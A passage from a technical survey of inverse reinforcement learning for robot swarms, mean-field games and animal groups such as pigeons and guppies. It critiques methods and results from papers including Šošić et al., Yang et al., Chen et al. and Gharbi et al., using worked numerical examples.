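Proposition 2 adapts the Ng and Russell condition to agents that know only their observations. Fix one agent, and let $P_a$ contain the transition probabilities between global states when this agent takes action $a$ and the others follow the common policy. Let $P_o$ have one row per observation, which lists the probabilities of the possible global states given that observation. If $a_1$ is the action that the policy picks, the condition is

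$$P_o\,(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Without $P_o$, this is the condition for an agent that knows the global state, and it requires the chosen action to be at least as good as the alternatives in every global state. Multiplying by $P_o$ averages these comparisons over the states that the agent cannot tell apart, so the chosen action only has to be at least as good on average.

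Any reward that satisfies the global condition also satisfies the local one, because an average of nonnegative numbers is nonnegative. The converse is false, as the robot that drives past a charging station outside its sensor range shows. Suppose there is a hidden station nearby in one case out of ten. Driving on is worse than searching by 5 in that case and better by 1 in the other nine. The global condition rules out the robot's true reward because of the one bad case, but the local condition allows it because driving on is better on average, by $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 5 = 0.4$.

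The paper's equation for the global condition mistakenly uses $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})$ instead of its inverse, which appears in Oh's derivation and in Proposition 2 itself. Both versions give the same inequality in the two-state world, but they differ on a longer route. Suppose an agent walks from home to a path and then to food, where it stays and earns 1 per step. It earns nothing elsewhere, and at each step it could instead stay where it is. With $\gamma = 0.9$, being at home is worth 8.1, being on the path 9 and being at the food 10, so walking to the path is better than staying at home by 0.9. The printed formula gives −0.9, so it would wrongly rule out the true reward. With the inverse restored, every global solution is also a local one.

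The local condition can miss improvements that the global one would detect, because it tests only a single departure from the policy. When an agent knows the state, if no single departure in any state improves on the policy, then no combination of departures does either. This no longer holds when different states look the same. Suppose a robot is at the left end of a corridor, a charger is two steps to the right, and the two positions before the charger look identical. The robot's policy is to go left whenever it sees the corridor. A single step to the right gains nothing because the robot then goes back, but going right every time would take it to the charger. A reward for reaching the charger therefore satisfies the local condition even though the robot never tries to reach it.

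Proposition 2 is mainly useful for understanding the problem, because applying it directly would require listing all global states. With the observations and actions from the Vicsek experiment, it would give only 432 inequalities, but calculating their coefficients would require averaging over every possible arrangement of 200 particles.

### An equilibrium may not be best for the swarm

Each agent in a swarMDP maximises its own return. Šošić et al. describe the result as a symmetric Nash equilibrium, in which everyone uses the same policy. As the corridor example shows, their method rules out only single departures. Even a true equilibrium can be bad for the group. The two colleagues who both use the old file format are at a symmetric equilibrium, although both would be better off if they both used the new one.

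Kaminka and Douchan (2025), in *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better*, describe a similar problem among robots that collect items and bring them home. Each robot learned how to respond to collisions from a reward based on the time between its own collisions, which it could measure without communicating. Robots often learned to save themselves time while delaying others, and the swarm collected less. For example, if a robot saves itself two seconds but delays the others by five in total, its reward rises even though the swarm loses three seconds. Kaminka and Douchan replaced this reward with one based on an estimate of how the swarm would do without the robot, which is designed to count such losses.

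An analyst could also make the opposite mistake and misread robots that serve the group well. Suppose a designer wants to minimise the total delay at a doorway and programs robots to give way, although any robot could save itself time by pushing ahead. If the analyst assumes that each robot maximises its own return, minimising its own delay can't explain why it gives way. The method might instead infer a reward for keeping a distance from other robots. That reward would reproduce the behaviour at this doorway, but it would also keep the robots apart in an emergency, when the designer would want them to move closer together and get through faster.

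### Identical agents without memory

The swap argument fails if agents want different things. Swapping a hungry fish with a well-fed one changes what happens next, even if each takes the other's exact position. If the analyst knows which fish are hungry, the argument still works within each group, so all the hungry fish share one local value and the well-fed fish share another. The analyst must then learn two rewards.

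If the groups are unknown, the analyst has to infer them from the tracks. *TRAIL-IRL* (2026) sorts unlabelled tracks into classes that can differ in their reward, in how consistently the agents act on it (the temperature), or in both. It fixes the scale of the reward because it could not otherwise separate that scale from the temperature. In simulations, it classified and predicted tracks better than a model with the same number of classes in which only the rewards could differ. Longer tracks improved the results.

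*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) traces this approach back to a 2011 method by Babes and colleagues. Their algorithm alternates between assigning each track to the reward that explains it best and re-estimating each reward from its assigned tracks. Some later versions also infer the number of classes. These methods would be a natural extension of the swarMDP, but they were designed for tracks from agents acting independently. In a swarm, a hungry fish changes what its well-fed neighbours do, so a neighbour's unusual track might reflect the hungry fish's behaviour more than the neighbour's own reward.

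Agents with the same reward may also behave differently. In Kaminka and Douchan's experiments, the swarms that did best had robots that learned different responses to the same situation. This can help when, for example, two robots approach a narrow gap from opposite sides and each sees the other waiting. If they have the same fixed policy, both go and collide, or both wait forever. They can get through if one has learned to go and the other to wait. An analyst who assumed identical policies would average the two behaviors and might infer that going and waiting have similar rewards.

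Randomness can also solve the problem at the gap, since sooner or later one robot will go while the other waits. The policies in the swarMDP are deterministic, which does not reduce the achievable reward if each observation identifies the global state. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) proves that a single agent without memory has an optimal policy that is deterministic wherever the observation identifies the state. For other observations, the best policy may have to randomise, and an agent in a swarm can almost never identify the global state.

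Memory would also help. A robot that remembers having waited could go next, if its history differs from the other robot's. Šošić and colleagues say that extending their model to policies with memory is straightforward, and the definitions do extend easily, but learning becomes harder. With 36 possible observations, a policy that uses the last three must handle up to 46,656 histories.

### The analyst chooses what the agents can see

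In the Vicsek experiment, the agents observe only their misalignment, so the method can't learn that they value anything else. The choice of observation determines most of the explanation, and the method learns only how much the agents value each angle of misalignment.

A real flock might align for another reason. *Learning to flock in open space by avoiding collisions and staying together* (2025) trained simulated agents with penalties for being too far apart and too close, but no reward for alignment. The agents still learned to align. Without the penalty for being too close, they stayed together but moved in a disordered swarm. If an analyst recorded the aligned flock and used misalignment as the only observation, the method would probably infer a reward for alignment. The two rewards would lead to different behavior in two distant birds flying in parallel. The birds would have no reason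 to change course if they valued only alignment, but should move closer if they valued staying together.

When agents observe more detail, more reward functions could explain their behaviour. *Discovering Individual Rewards in Collective Behavior through Inverse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wälchli, Weber and Koumoutsakos, 2023) simulates 25 fish that swim in a circle, a pattern called milling. Each fish observes the distances and angles to its seven nearest neighbours and their relative swimming directions, 35 numbers in total. A neural network converts the observation and action into a reward that all the fish share. The learned policy reproduced the milling, with an average rotation of about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, similar to the demonstrations.

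The learned reward doesn't explain why fish might want to mill. The network limits each reward to between −0.5 and 0.5, and the demonstrations earned the maximum total of about 500 over 1,000 steps. Changing a fish's direction had little effect on its reward at the disordered start but a large effect once the group was milling. The network may therefore have learned mainly to recognise the demonstrated pattern. Wälchli and colleagues acknowledge that the network is hard to interpret and that the user still has to choose the states and actions.

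*Learning to Imitate Spatial Organization in Multi-robot Systems* (Agunloye, Ramchurn and Soorati, 2024) uses features that are easier to interpret. The features for each of three simulated drones were its distances to the other drones and to fixed objects, which also describe how it interacts with its surroundings. Each drone had its own discriminator, but every discriminator could use demonstrations from all the experts so that it would not penalise a drone for behaving like a different expert. Such a penalty would make no sense because the drones are interchangeable. The drones gathered, found a home position and avoided obstacles almost as well as the experts.

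Agunloye and colleagues' method improved on an earlier one with a single discriminator, and they attribute this to both the features and the shared demonstrations. They changed the features, the number of discriminators and the sharing at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Their method is also a form of GAIL, so it gives the analyst no reward to examine.

### Can local information explain what the group does?

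Šošić and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the expert's behaviour can be rebuilt from local interactions. This assumption is reasonable for starlings but not for every group that looks like a swarm. In a drone light show, for example, a computer assigns each drone a place in the picture. If the picture is a horse, a drone that observes only its neighbours' positions can't determine whether it belongs in the head or the tail. No local reward could make identical drones without memory reproduce the show reliably from those observations.

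In the Ising model, a central controller could set every spin to +1 in a single step and bring the energy to zero. Atoms that follow the majority of their neighbours can get stuck if half the grid is +1 and the other half is −1. An atom next to a straight border between the halves, away from the edges of the grid, has 14 neighbours with its own spin and 10 with the opposite spin, so it does not flip. The border stays where it is, although every atom next to it would have less energy if all the spins agreed.

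Work on imitation has measured how closely local agents can copy a controller with more information. *Complex-Valued GNNs for Distributed Basis-Invariant Control of Planar Systems* (2026) trains a graph neural network to imitate a flocking controller in which every robot is connected to every other. The network passes information only between locally connected robots. As *Learning Decentralized Swarms Using Rotation Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes, such training reduces the average difference between the action an expert calculates for each agent from the whole swarm's state and the action the network calculates from the information available to that agent.

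These methods produce a controller rather than a reward, but an analyst could use the same idea as a check before applying IRL. The analyst would train a flexible policy to predict the recorded actions from local observations alone. If even the best such policy can't reproduce the group's behaviour, no reward based on those observations can explain it through a policy of that kind. The analyst would then have to give the agents more information or memory, or consider a central controller. A good fit is weaker evidence, because a central controller's orders may happen to follow a local rule. If a computer told every particle in the Vicsek model to adopt the average heading of its neighbours, the recording would be the same as if the particles followed that rule themselves.

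## Very large populations that respond to their own distribution

Mean-field games, which Huang and colleagues (2006) and Lasry and Lions (2007) introduced independently, model populations of identical agents so large that no single agent noticeably changes the totals. Each agent therefore responds to the distribution of the population over the possible states instead of to other individuals. For example, a commuter choosing between two roads responds to how many people use each one, regardless of who they are, whereas a fish in a swarMDP responds to the neighbours it can perceive.

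This distribution is the mean field, $\mu$, and $\mu(s)$ is the share of agents in local state $s$. Using $\mu$ in place of the global state makes the problem much smaller. A hundred agents, each with ten local states, have $10^{100}$ global states, but their distribution is a list of ten numbers, as it would be for a million agents.

### Equilibrium in a crowd

An agent in state $s$ that takes action $a$ receives the reward $r(s,a,\mu)$ and moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a,\mu)$. If everyone follows the policy $\pi$, which may change over time, the distribution evolves as

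$$\mu_{t+1}(s') = \sum_s \mu_t(s) \sum_a \pi_t(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, \mu_t).$$

Let $J(\mu,\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of one agent that follows $\pi$ while the population's distribution follows $\mu$. A pair $(\mu^*,\pi^*)$ is a mean-field equilibrium if $\pi^*$ maximizes $J(\mu^*,\pi)$ over $\pi$ and $\mu^*$ is the distribution that results when everyone follows $\pi^*$. A social optimum maximizes $J$ over all pairs $(\mu,\pi)$ in which $\mu$ results from everyone following $\pi$. A single agent choosing its own policy takes $\mu$ as given, whereas a controller who changes everyone's policy also changes $\mu$.

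Suppose travellers choose between two roads. Road 1 gives each traveller on it a reward of $-cx$, where $x$ is the share of travellers on that road, and road 2 gives a reward of $-1$. The true $c$ is 2. Selfish travellers move to road 1 until it is no better than road 2, which happens when $2x = 1$, so half take each road and everyone receives −1. The average reward, $-cx^2 - (1-x)$, is highest when $2cx = 1$, which gives $x = 1/4$ and an average of −0.875. This is not an equilibrium, because a traveller on road 2 could switch and receive −0.5.

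Suppose an analyst sees half the travellers on road 1 and wants to infer $c$. If the analyst assumes that the travellers are selfish, the equation is $c/2 = 1$, so $c = 2$. If the analyst assumes that they maximise total welfare, the equation is $2cx = 1$ with $x = 1/2$, so $c = 1$, which is half the true value.

The second analyst's predictions may still be correct. If roadworks reduce the payoff of road 2 to −1.5, selfish travellers settle at $2x = 1.5$. The second analyst, who believes that travellers cooperate and that the crowding cost is 1, solves the same equation and correctly predicts $x = 3/4$. The mistake matters when someone wants to improve the traffic. A toll of 0.5 on road 1 would bring selfish travellers to the social optimum, but the second analyst recommends no toll because she thinks they are already at the optimum.

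### The population as one decision-maker

Yang, Ye and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Deep Mean Field Games for Modeling Large Population Behavior*, were the first to apply IRL to mean-field games. They studied how people on Twitter move between topics. A share $\mu_i$ of the population is on topic $i$, and a fraction $P_{ij}$ of those people move to topic $j$ in the next hour. Yang and colleagues turn this into a Markov decision process with a single decision-maker. Its state is the whole distribution $\mu$, its action is the whole matrix $P$, and its reward is the population's average:

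$$R(\mu, P) = \sum_i \mu_i \sum_j P_{ij}\, r_{ij}(\mu, P_i),$$

where $P_i$ is row $i$ of the matrix. Single-agent maximum entropy IRL can then learn $R$ from recorded distributions and movements. This amounts to assuming a central mediator with equal weights, although Yang and colleagues intended it as a way to solve the game.

Their proof that the two problems have the same solution has a gap. It treats the value of being on each topic in the next hour as fixed when choosing the current movements. This is correct for an individual, but a decision-maker who moves the whole population changes those values. In a two-step version of the road example, travellers leave home in the first step, and crowding lowers their reward in the second. When each traveller takes the crowding as given, half end up on road 1. A single decision-maker sends only a quarter there, because sending fewer people makes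 the road better for those who use it.

The Twitter data covered 406 users in Atlanta over 27 days. It included hourly counts from 9 a.m. to midnight for 14 trending topics and for a category of people who posted on none of them. Yang and colleagues trained on 21 days and predicted each of the other six from that day's opening distribution. They measured error by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the predicted and actual distributions match.

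| Method | Error at the end of the day | Average error over the day |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field model | 0.0029 | 0.0049 |
| Vector autoregression | 0.0070 | 0.0081 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The mean-field model's errors were 58 and 40 per cent lower than those of the vector autoregression, which predicts each distribution as a linear function of earlier ones. But the comparison methods were weak. The autoregression used 18 earlier hours, which required estimating about 4,050 coefficients from 336 hourly distributions. The neural network's error was more than 100 times the mean-field model's, which suggests the network had barely learned anything.

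The learned reward was highest when people were on popular topics and moving to even more popular ones. However, Yang and colleagues had already built an attraction to popular topics into the policy, with a single adjustable number controlling its strength. An analyst could have fitted that number to the recorded movements without learning a reward, and the paper doesn't report how well this would have predicted the test days. The step that learns the reward uses the full recordings of each training day, while the step that improves the policy needs only the day's opening distribution. Yang and colleagues describe the whole model as needing only the opening distribution, which is true only of the second step.

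### The reward of one individual

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, argue that treating the population as one decision-maker is valid only if the agents cooperate fully. Otherwise, the inferred reward is biased. Let $(\mu^E, \pi^E)$ be the observed distribution and policy. The population-level method looks for an average reward $\bar r$ that solves

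$$\max_{\bar r}\Big[J(\mu^E,\pi^E) - \max_{(\mu,\pi)} J(\mu,\pi)\Big],$$

where the inner maximum covers every pair in which $\mu$ results from $\pi$. Chen and colleagues instead look for an individual reward $r$ that solves

$$\max_{r}\Big[J(\mu^E,\pi^E) - \max_{\pi} J(\mu^E,\pi)\Big].$$

The second problem keeps the observed distribution fixed, so it compares the agent's policy only with other policies that agent could have followed in the same population. In the road example, the population-level method compares $x = 1/2$ with every other way of dividing the travellers and infers $c = 1$. The individual-level method compares the two roads for one traveller while half of the other travellers take each road, and infers $c = 2$.

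Chen and colleagues state that a unique equilibrium is also a social optimum, which would make the population-level method safe whenever there is only one equilibrium. The road example is a counterexample because its only equilibrium is at 1/2 and its social optimum is at 1/4.

Their method, MFIRL, estimates $\mu^E$ by counting how often the recorded agents are in each state at each time. It then adjusts a neural network that represents the reward until the observed policy does about as well as the best policy against that distribution. They prove that, with unlimited data, the true reward is a solution. Zero reward is also a solution, as in ordinary IRL, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the method finds the true reward.

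They tested both methods on five simulated models with 100 agents each. In one, firms decide whether to improve their products. A firm earns 0.03 per step for each point of its own quality, loses 0.2 for each point of average quality, and pays 0.2 whenever it invests. Investing can be worthwhile for a single firm, but if every firm improves by one point, each loses 0.17 per step. The group would do best if nobody invested. An analyst who sees firms investing and assumes they are cooperating must therefore infer the wrong reward.

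After learning the rewards, Chen and colleagues changed how the environments worked. They then compared the socially optimal policy under each learned reward with the one under the true reward. Smaller numbers in the table mean the two policies are closer.

| Model | Demonstrating agents | Policy error, individual-level | Policy error, population-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product investment | Selfish | 0.305 | 1.130 |
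| Malware spread | Selfish | 0.411 | 1.466 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Selfish | 7.089 | 7.550 |
| Virus infection | Cooperative | 1.544 | 1.892 |
| Left or right | Cooperative | 0.683 | 0.734 |

As expected from the argument, the differences are largest in the investment and malware models, where the demonstrating agents were selfish. The returns differed much less. In the investment model, they were −35.5 for the individual-level method and −35.9 for the population-level one, compared with −35.1 for the true reward. It is doubtful that −35.1 is a social optimum, because firms that never invested would average about −30.2 under the published settings.

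MFIRL also needs less data than the population-level method when the agents cooperate. One run with 100 agents provides 100 trajectories for MFIRL, but only one example of a population's behaviour for the population-level method.

If a population cooperates, the population-level reading is correct. Cao and colleagues, whose recovered cost produced nearly the right behaviour with very different weights, say that earlier mean-field IRL had not explored cooperative populations. Yang and colleagues had in effect already studied that case, though they presented it as a game.

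### Agents that make mistakes

Real commuters sometimes choose an inferior action, which agents at an exact equilibrium never do. The current version of *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) allows for this with the same bonus for randomness that Freihaut and Ramponi use. The equilibrium is again guaranteed to be unique only if the bonus is large.

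Maximum entropy IRL is difficult here because each new guess at the reward changes the equilibrium distribution, which in turn changes the rewards and transitions that every agent faces. The paper's method, MF-AIRL, avoids this by estimating the distribution from the demonstrations and keeping it fixed. This leaves a single-agent problem that adversarial IRL can solve, using a discriminator that also takes the distribution as input.

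MF-AIRL had the lowest policy error in the investment model when the agents were imperfect and the environment had changed, at 0.24, compared with 0.78 for MFIRL and 1.06 for the population-level method. When the demonstrations came from an exact equilibrium and the environment stayed the same, MFIRL did slightly better than MF-AIRL. Its error was 0.44 in the investment model and 1.34 in the virus model, compared with 0.45 and 1.50 for MF-AIRL.

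The figures in the table above need checking before anyone relies on them. The 2022 paper gives the five individual-level errors for MFIRL in changed environments, but the adversarial paper gives the same errors and spreads, rounded to two decimals, for MF-AIRL in unchanged environments with slightly imperfect agents. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so at least one of the papers' tables probably contains an error. The road example shows that the population-level method is biased without relying on either table.

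### Between selfishness and cooperation

People may care about others without being fully cooperative. Suppose each traveller counts a fraction $a$ of the delay they cause to others. At equilibrium, $(1+a)cx = 1$. If half are on road 1, the analyst learns only that $(1+a)c = 2$. Selfish travellers ($a = 0$) with $c = 2$, fully altruistic ones ($a = 1$) with $c = 1$, and travellers with $a = 0.25$ and $c = 1.6$ all behave identically.

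Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi (2026), in *Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level in Mixed-Individual Mean Field Games*, show when an analyst can separate altruism from another unknown cost. Their example is a regulator who wants to prevent people from overusing a common resource, such as a fishery. An agent's state $X_t$ is the wealth it has gained from the resource, and its action $\alpha_t$ is its effort. It minimises

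$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\int_0^T \Big[c_\alpha \alpha_t^2 + c_x X_t^2 + c_\mu\big(\lambda \bar m_t + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[X_t]\big)^2\Big]\,dt.$$

Here $\bar m_t$ is the population's average wealth, which the agent takes as given, and $\mathbb{E}[X_t]$ is the average that the agent's own policy produces. The agent is selfish if $\lambda = 1$ and fully cooperative if $\lambda = 0$. The regulator sets $c_x$ and $c_\mu$ and wants to learn the labour cost $c_\alpha$ and the altruism level $1-\lambda$.

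At equilibrium, the agent's effort is linear in its wealth, $\alpha_t = k(t)X_t + b(t)$. The slope $k$ depends on the labour cost but not on altruism, so the regulator can use it to calculate $c_\alpha$. For a given average wealth, the intercept $b$ is proportional to $1-\lambda$, so the regulator can calculate the altruism level from $b$ and the observed average. A selfish agent has $b = 0$ because it cannot affect the population's average and so ignores the charge on it. If the regulator didn't know $c_\mu$, it could learn only the product $c_\mu(1-\lambda)$, which is the same problem as on the roads.

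In a simulation of 100 agents with a labour cost of 1 and an altruism level of 0.1, the estimated labour cost was off by about $2 \times 10^{-10}$. The altruism estimate became more precise as the number of observed runs rose from 1 to 50. Such a small error in the labour cost is expected, because the simulated agents follow the straight line exactly and the regulator records their actions without error. The agents also use the strategy for an infinite population, so the simulation doesn't cover the case where they play the equilibrium of the 100-agent game.

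### When the population is small

With three travellers on the two roads, one takes road 1 at a cost of 2/3. A second would raise the cost there to 4/3, so the other two stay on road 2. An analyst who saw a third of the travellers on road 1 and used the formula for an infinite population would infer $c = 3$ instead of 2. With 100 travellers, 49 or 50 take road 1 and the estimate is at most 2.04. The approximation is good here because each traveller adds only a hundredth of the total traffic. It would be worse if the travellers included a few delivery companies that each controlled many vans.

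### When agents are not identical

Mean-field IRL assumes that agents are identical, as the swarMDP does. Suppose half the travellers are patient, with $c = 1$, and half are in a hurry, with $c = 4$. All the patient ones take road 1 and all the hurried ones take road 2. An analyst who assumes identical travellers sees half on each road and infers $c = 2$, which is wrong for both groups.

In *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) give each recorded trajectory a hidden type, such as a taxi driver's preferences about trips. They infer the type from the trajectory and let the reward depend on it, much as Gruver and colleagues did for motorway drivers. They report that the method increased drivers' average profit in a taxi-pricing problem with real passenger data.

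But their model gives each type its own mean-field game, in which agents respond only to the distribution of their own type. This suits taxi fleets in separate cities better than drivers who share the same streets. In the two-road example, a separate game for the hurried travellers would treat road 1 as empty because none of them use it, so crowding could not explain why they avoid it. The adversarial paper suggests including the type in each agent's state instead, so that a single distribution includes everyone. This would handle the roads correctly, but the analyst would need to know each agent's type.

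### What each agent has to know

A mean-field policy uses only the agent's own state and the time, but to choose the best policy, the agent must know how the whole population's distribution will develop. It could calculate this from the starting distribution and everyone's policy, or learn it from experience. Either way, it needs some global knowledge, although much less than the full global state.

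Some populations plausibly have this knowledge. Twitter shows users trending topics, and people who commute by car learn how busy each road usually is. Experience is most useful when the distribution has stopped changing. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework for Forward RL* (2024) studies this stationary case, and *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) extends it to a richer class of rewards. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) replaces discounted total reward with long-run average reward.

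A herring in a shoal of a million has no such list and may never meet the same distribution twice. If agents misjudge the distribution, an analyst who assumes they know it will infer the wrong reward. Suppose travellers always think road 1 has 80 per cent of its actual traffic. They settle where $2 \times 0.8x = 1$, so 62.5 per cent take road 1, and the analyst infers $c = 1.6$ instead of the true value, 2.

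The analyst may also have incomplete information. For example, a road sensor counts cars without identifying them, so it records their distribution but not their individual trajectories. In their study of altruism, Cao and colleagues leave such aggregate data for later work, along with mixed populations and partially observed behaviour. They expect identifying the reward to remain difficult in these cases.

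## Reward learning on real robot swarms and animal groups

Šošić and colleagues had to record a working flock before they could learn a reward from it. Someone who wants a new behaviour from real robots has no such recording, because making one would require robots that already do the job. In *Show me what you want* (Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues, 2023), an operator demonstrates only the result, as a set of final positions for 20 robots. These positions specify what the swarm should achieve but not how any robot should move. Since no expert has performed the task, the method is meant to recover the operator's own reward.

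### From final positions to a controller

The features describe how far the robots are from landmarks, which are the black or white regions on the floor and each robot's nearest neighbour. If $d$ is the diameter of the arena, a distance $x$ becomes

$$\phi = 10^{-2x/d}.$$

This value is 1 at the landmark, 0.1 at half the arena's diameter away and 0.01 on the far side of the arena. If a wall blocks the straight path to a region, the value is 0. The robots are interchangeable, so the method sorts the values for each landmark from largest to smallest. Three robots at distances of 0, half a diameter and a full diameter always give (1, 0.1, 0.01), regardless of which robot is at which distance. An arena with one coloured region gives 40 features for 20 robots, and the most complicated arena gives 100.

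Gharbi and colleagues' method, Demo-Cho, uses Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning with feature expectations that describe only the end of a run. In each round, the algorithm updates the feature weights using all the controllers found so far. An existing design program, Chocolate, then searches for a new controller that scores well on the weighted sum of features. Chocolate builds each controller by combining ready-made behaviours and conditions into a state machine. For example, a robot might wander until it reaches a black patch of floor, then stop. Each of the 50 rounds used up to 10,000 simulated runs. The behaviour usually resembled the demonstrations after 10 rounds and rarely improved after 40.

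The weighted sum is a reward shared by the whole team, and calculating it requires the positions of all 20 robots, which the simulator has but the robots don't. An e-puck, the small two-wheeled robot in these experiments, senses nearby obstacles, light, the colour of the floor beneath it, and the number and average direction of its neighbours. Its state machine uses only these readings. The positions of all the robots are therefore needed only before deployment, and the robots never have to calculate the reward themselves.

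The drawback is that the weights are specific to one swarm size. For example, a weight may apply to the sixth-farthest of 20 robots, and that robot has no obvious counterpart in a swarm of 50. Gharbi and colleagues tested only swarms of 20.

### Comparison with a known objective

The four missions came from earlier work, which had already defined an objective for each.

| Mission | Task | Original objective |
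|---|---|---|
| Homing | Gather on a black circle | Robots on the circle after 180 seconds |
| Aggregation with ambient cues | Gather quickly on a black circle, with a white circle and a light as cues | Robots on the black circle, summed over 180 seconds |
| Shelter with ambient cues | Quickly enter a white area with walls on three sides | Robots in the shelter, summed over 180 seconds |
| Coverage with forbidden areas | Spread out but avoid three black circles | Average distance from a point in the arena to the nearest robot outside the circles; lower is better |

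Demo-Cho received five demonstrations per mission. Chocolate on its own and EvoStick, which evolves a neural network, received the original objective instead. Gharbi and colleagues ran each method ten times per mission and scored all controllers on the original objective.

Demo-Cho, Chocolate and EvoStick did about equally well in simulation. All three did worse on physical robots. There, Demo-Cho and Chocolate again performed similarly in every mission, and both beat EvoStick in aggregation. Demo-Cho and Chocolate build their controllers from the same parts, so their similar results are reasonable evidence that learning the objective did not make the move to real robots much harder.

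The result is weaker evidence that demonstrations are as good as a known objective. Demo-Cho had 50 times as many simulations as the other two methods, but they had the advantage of being scored on the function they had optimised. Ten runs per method may also be too few to detect a moderate difference. Gharbi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and suggest having two experts each write an objective, one for the conventional methods to optimise and the other for scoring every method.

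Two of the original objectives reward speed, which can't be measured from final positions. Demo-Cho still did as well as the others, perhaps because a controller that reliably gathers the swarm within three minutes tends to gather it early. A task such as patrolling, where the robots must keep moving, would be much harder to express through final positions.

The learned weights make sense for homing, where they mostly reward bringing in the robots farthest from the black circle. The coverage weights are stranger. The largest ones reward having a robot close to each forbidden area, and the feature is highest when the robot is standing on it. This is probably because a well-spread swarm of 20 always has a robot near each one, while a badly spread swarm may not. The resulting controllers mostly performed well, but in an arena where the forbidden areas were holes, the same reward would favour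 sending a robot into each hole.

### Demonstrating movement

In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (Kraus and Kuckling, 2026), an operator demonstrates the whole behaviour. The operator directs three simulated robots with commands such as "stop", "come" and "leave", or places beacons that trigger a command when a robot reaches them. The method is a form of GAIL, so it gives no reusable reward. Its discriminator receives 23 measurements of the whole swarm, such as average speed and how tightly the robots are grouped. The controller uses one robot's sensors, so only the training needs global information, as with Demo-Cho.

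Their foraging task shows why demonstrations can be useful even when the objective is known. The robots had to travel back and forth between two coloured areas, earning 10 points for each item they picked up or delivered. The operator's demonstrations usually scored more than 150, whereas no run of a controller trained directly on the points reached 100. Yet the imitation method didn't learn the task from these demonstrations. Its robots moved faster than at the start of training, but still at random. Kraus and Kuckling suspect that the discriminator distinguished these robots from the operator's so easily that small improvements earned no extra reward.

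The method also failed to learn a constant speed. Kraus and Kuckling conclude that it matched the demonstrations in the other four missions, but this overstates the results. When the robots learned gathering from human demonstrations, they scored lower than the demonstrations, and when they learned to spread out, they did only slightly better than random controllers. The behaviours were still recognisable on three real robots, which attempted every mission except foraging. Kraus and Kuckling leave other swarm sizes for future work.

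### Pigeons

Animal groups have no operator to say what they are supposed to achieve. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bird Flocking Behavior*, a short workshop paper by Pinsler, Maag and colleagues (2018), used GPS recordings of homing pigeons that Nagy and colleagues had published in 2010. The recordings give each bird's position every 0.2 seconds, to within one or two metres horizontally and much less accurately in height. Pinsler and colleagues recalculated velocity and acceleration from the positions.

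Each bird had its own reward, rather than one shared by identical agents, because Nagy and colleagues had found that some pigeons lead and others follow. Some features rewarded staying close to other birds, avoiding crowding and flying in the same direction. Others penalised sharp acceleration and flying at the back or on the right of the flock, since leaders tend to fly at the front and on the left. Maximum entropy IRL then estimated the feature weights.

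For the main test, Pinsler and colleagues took a homing flight by nine pigeons, learned one bird's reward from 30 seconds of it and predicted the bird's path over the next 30. They compared four sets of features:

| Features | Error on training data | Error on unseen data |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction, spacing, alignment and acceleration, relative to each bird and the flock's average | 0.145 | 0.295 |
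| The same four types, relative to each bird but not the average | 0.169 | 0.367 |
| A basic set built around the flock's average | 0.395 | 0.395 |
| A set that includes position at the back or on the right of the flock | 0.231 | 0.267 |

The first set fitted the training data best, but its error doubled on unseen data, which the last set predicted better. All four sets kept the bird in the flock. However, the test covers only one bird for the half minute immediately after the training data. It also lacks a simple baseline, such as assuming that the bird keeps its place relative to the others.

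Pinsler and colleagues then applied rewards learned from a homing flight to a free flight around the birds' loft. The simulated birds still flew sensibly, though the paper shows this only as a plot. The team also tried to infer from the learned weights which birds followed which, but the answer changed from flight to flight.

*Learning swarm behaviour from a flock of homing pigeons* (Islam, 2026) uses four free flights by ten pigeons from the same dataset and takes the hierarchy from Nagy and colleagues as given. Each of the nine followers tries to copy the path of the bird ahead after a delay of 0.2 or 0.6 seconds. Each follower's cost function is a weighted sum of squared position error, squared velocity error and squared acceleration, each along three axes. Only the weight on vertical acceleration is fixed, at 1.

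The weights on position were zero, and those on horizontal acceleration were large. For one pigeon, the acceleration weights along the two horizontal axes were about 39 and 38 over the four flights combined. Islam suggests that the birds may be saving energy and matching velocity rather than position. But for another pigeon, the weight along one of these axes ranged from about 5 to 279 across flights, and Islam acknowledges that the solution isn't unique.

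In this model, movement along each axis is independent of the other two. Doubling all the weights for one horizontal axis therefore leaves the best flight path unchanged, so no recording can determine how those weights compare with the vertical ones. This means more varied flights could not reveal the true weights, although Islam expects that they would. The study doesn't test whether the fitted costs predict a flight left out of the fitting.

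### Guppies

Schafer and Wikle, whose method recovered the true costs in a simulation, also applied it to real fish. The data came from 26 trials, each with ten guppies in a square tank, filmed from above at ten frames per second. One corner had gravel and shade for shelter, and the fish started in the opposite corner. The two features were how far a fish's heading differed from the group's average heading and how far it differed from the direction of the shelter. Dividing each angle into 36 bins gives 1,296 states.

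In their model, a fish has some natural tendency $\bar p_{ij}$ to move from state $i$ to state $j$ and pays a cost for departing from it. With no discounting, the best policy moves to state $j$ with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\bar p_{ij}\, e^{-v_j}}{\sum_k \bar p_{ik}\, e^{-v_k}},$$

where $v_j$ is the expected total cost from state $j$ onwards. Schafer and Wikle conclude that guppies value moving with the group more than heading for shelter, since the states with low cost cluster tightly around the group's heading and are more spread out around the shelter's direction.

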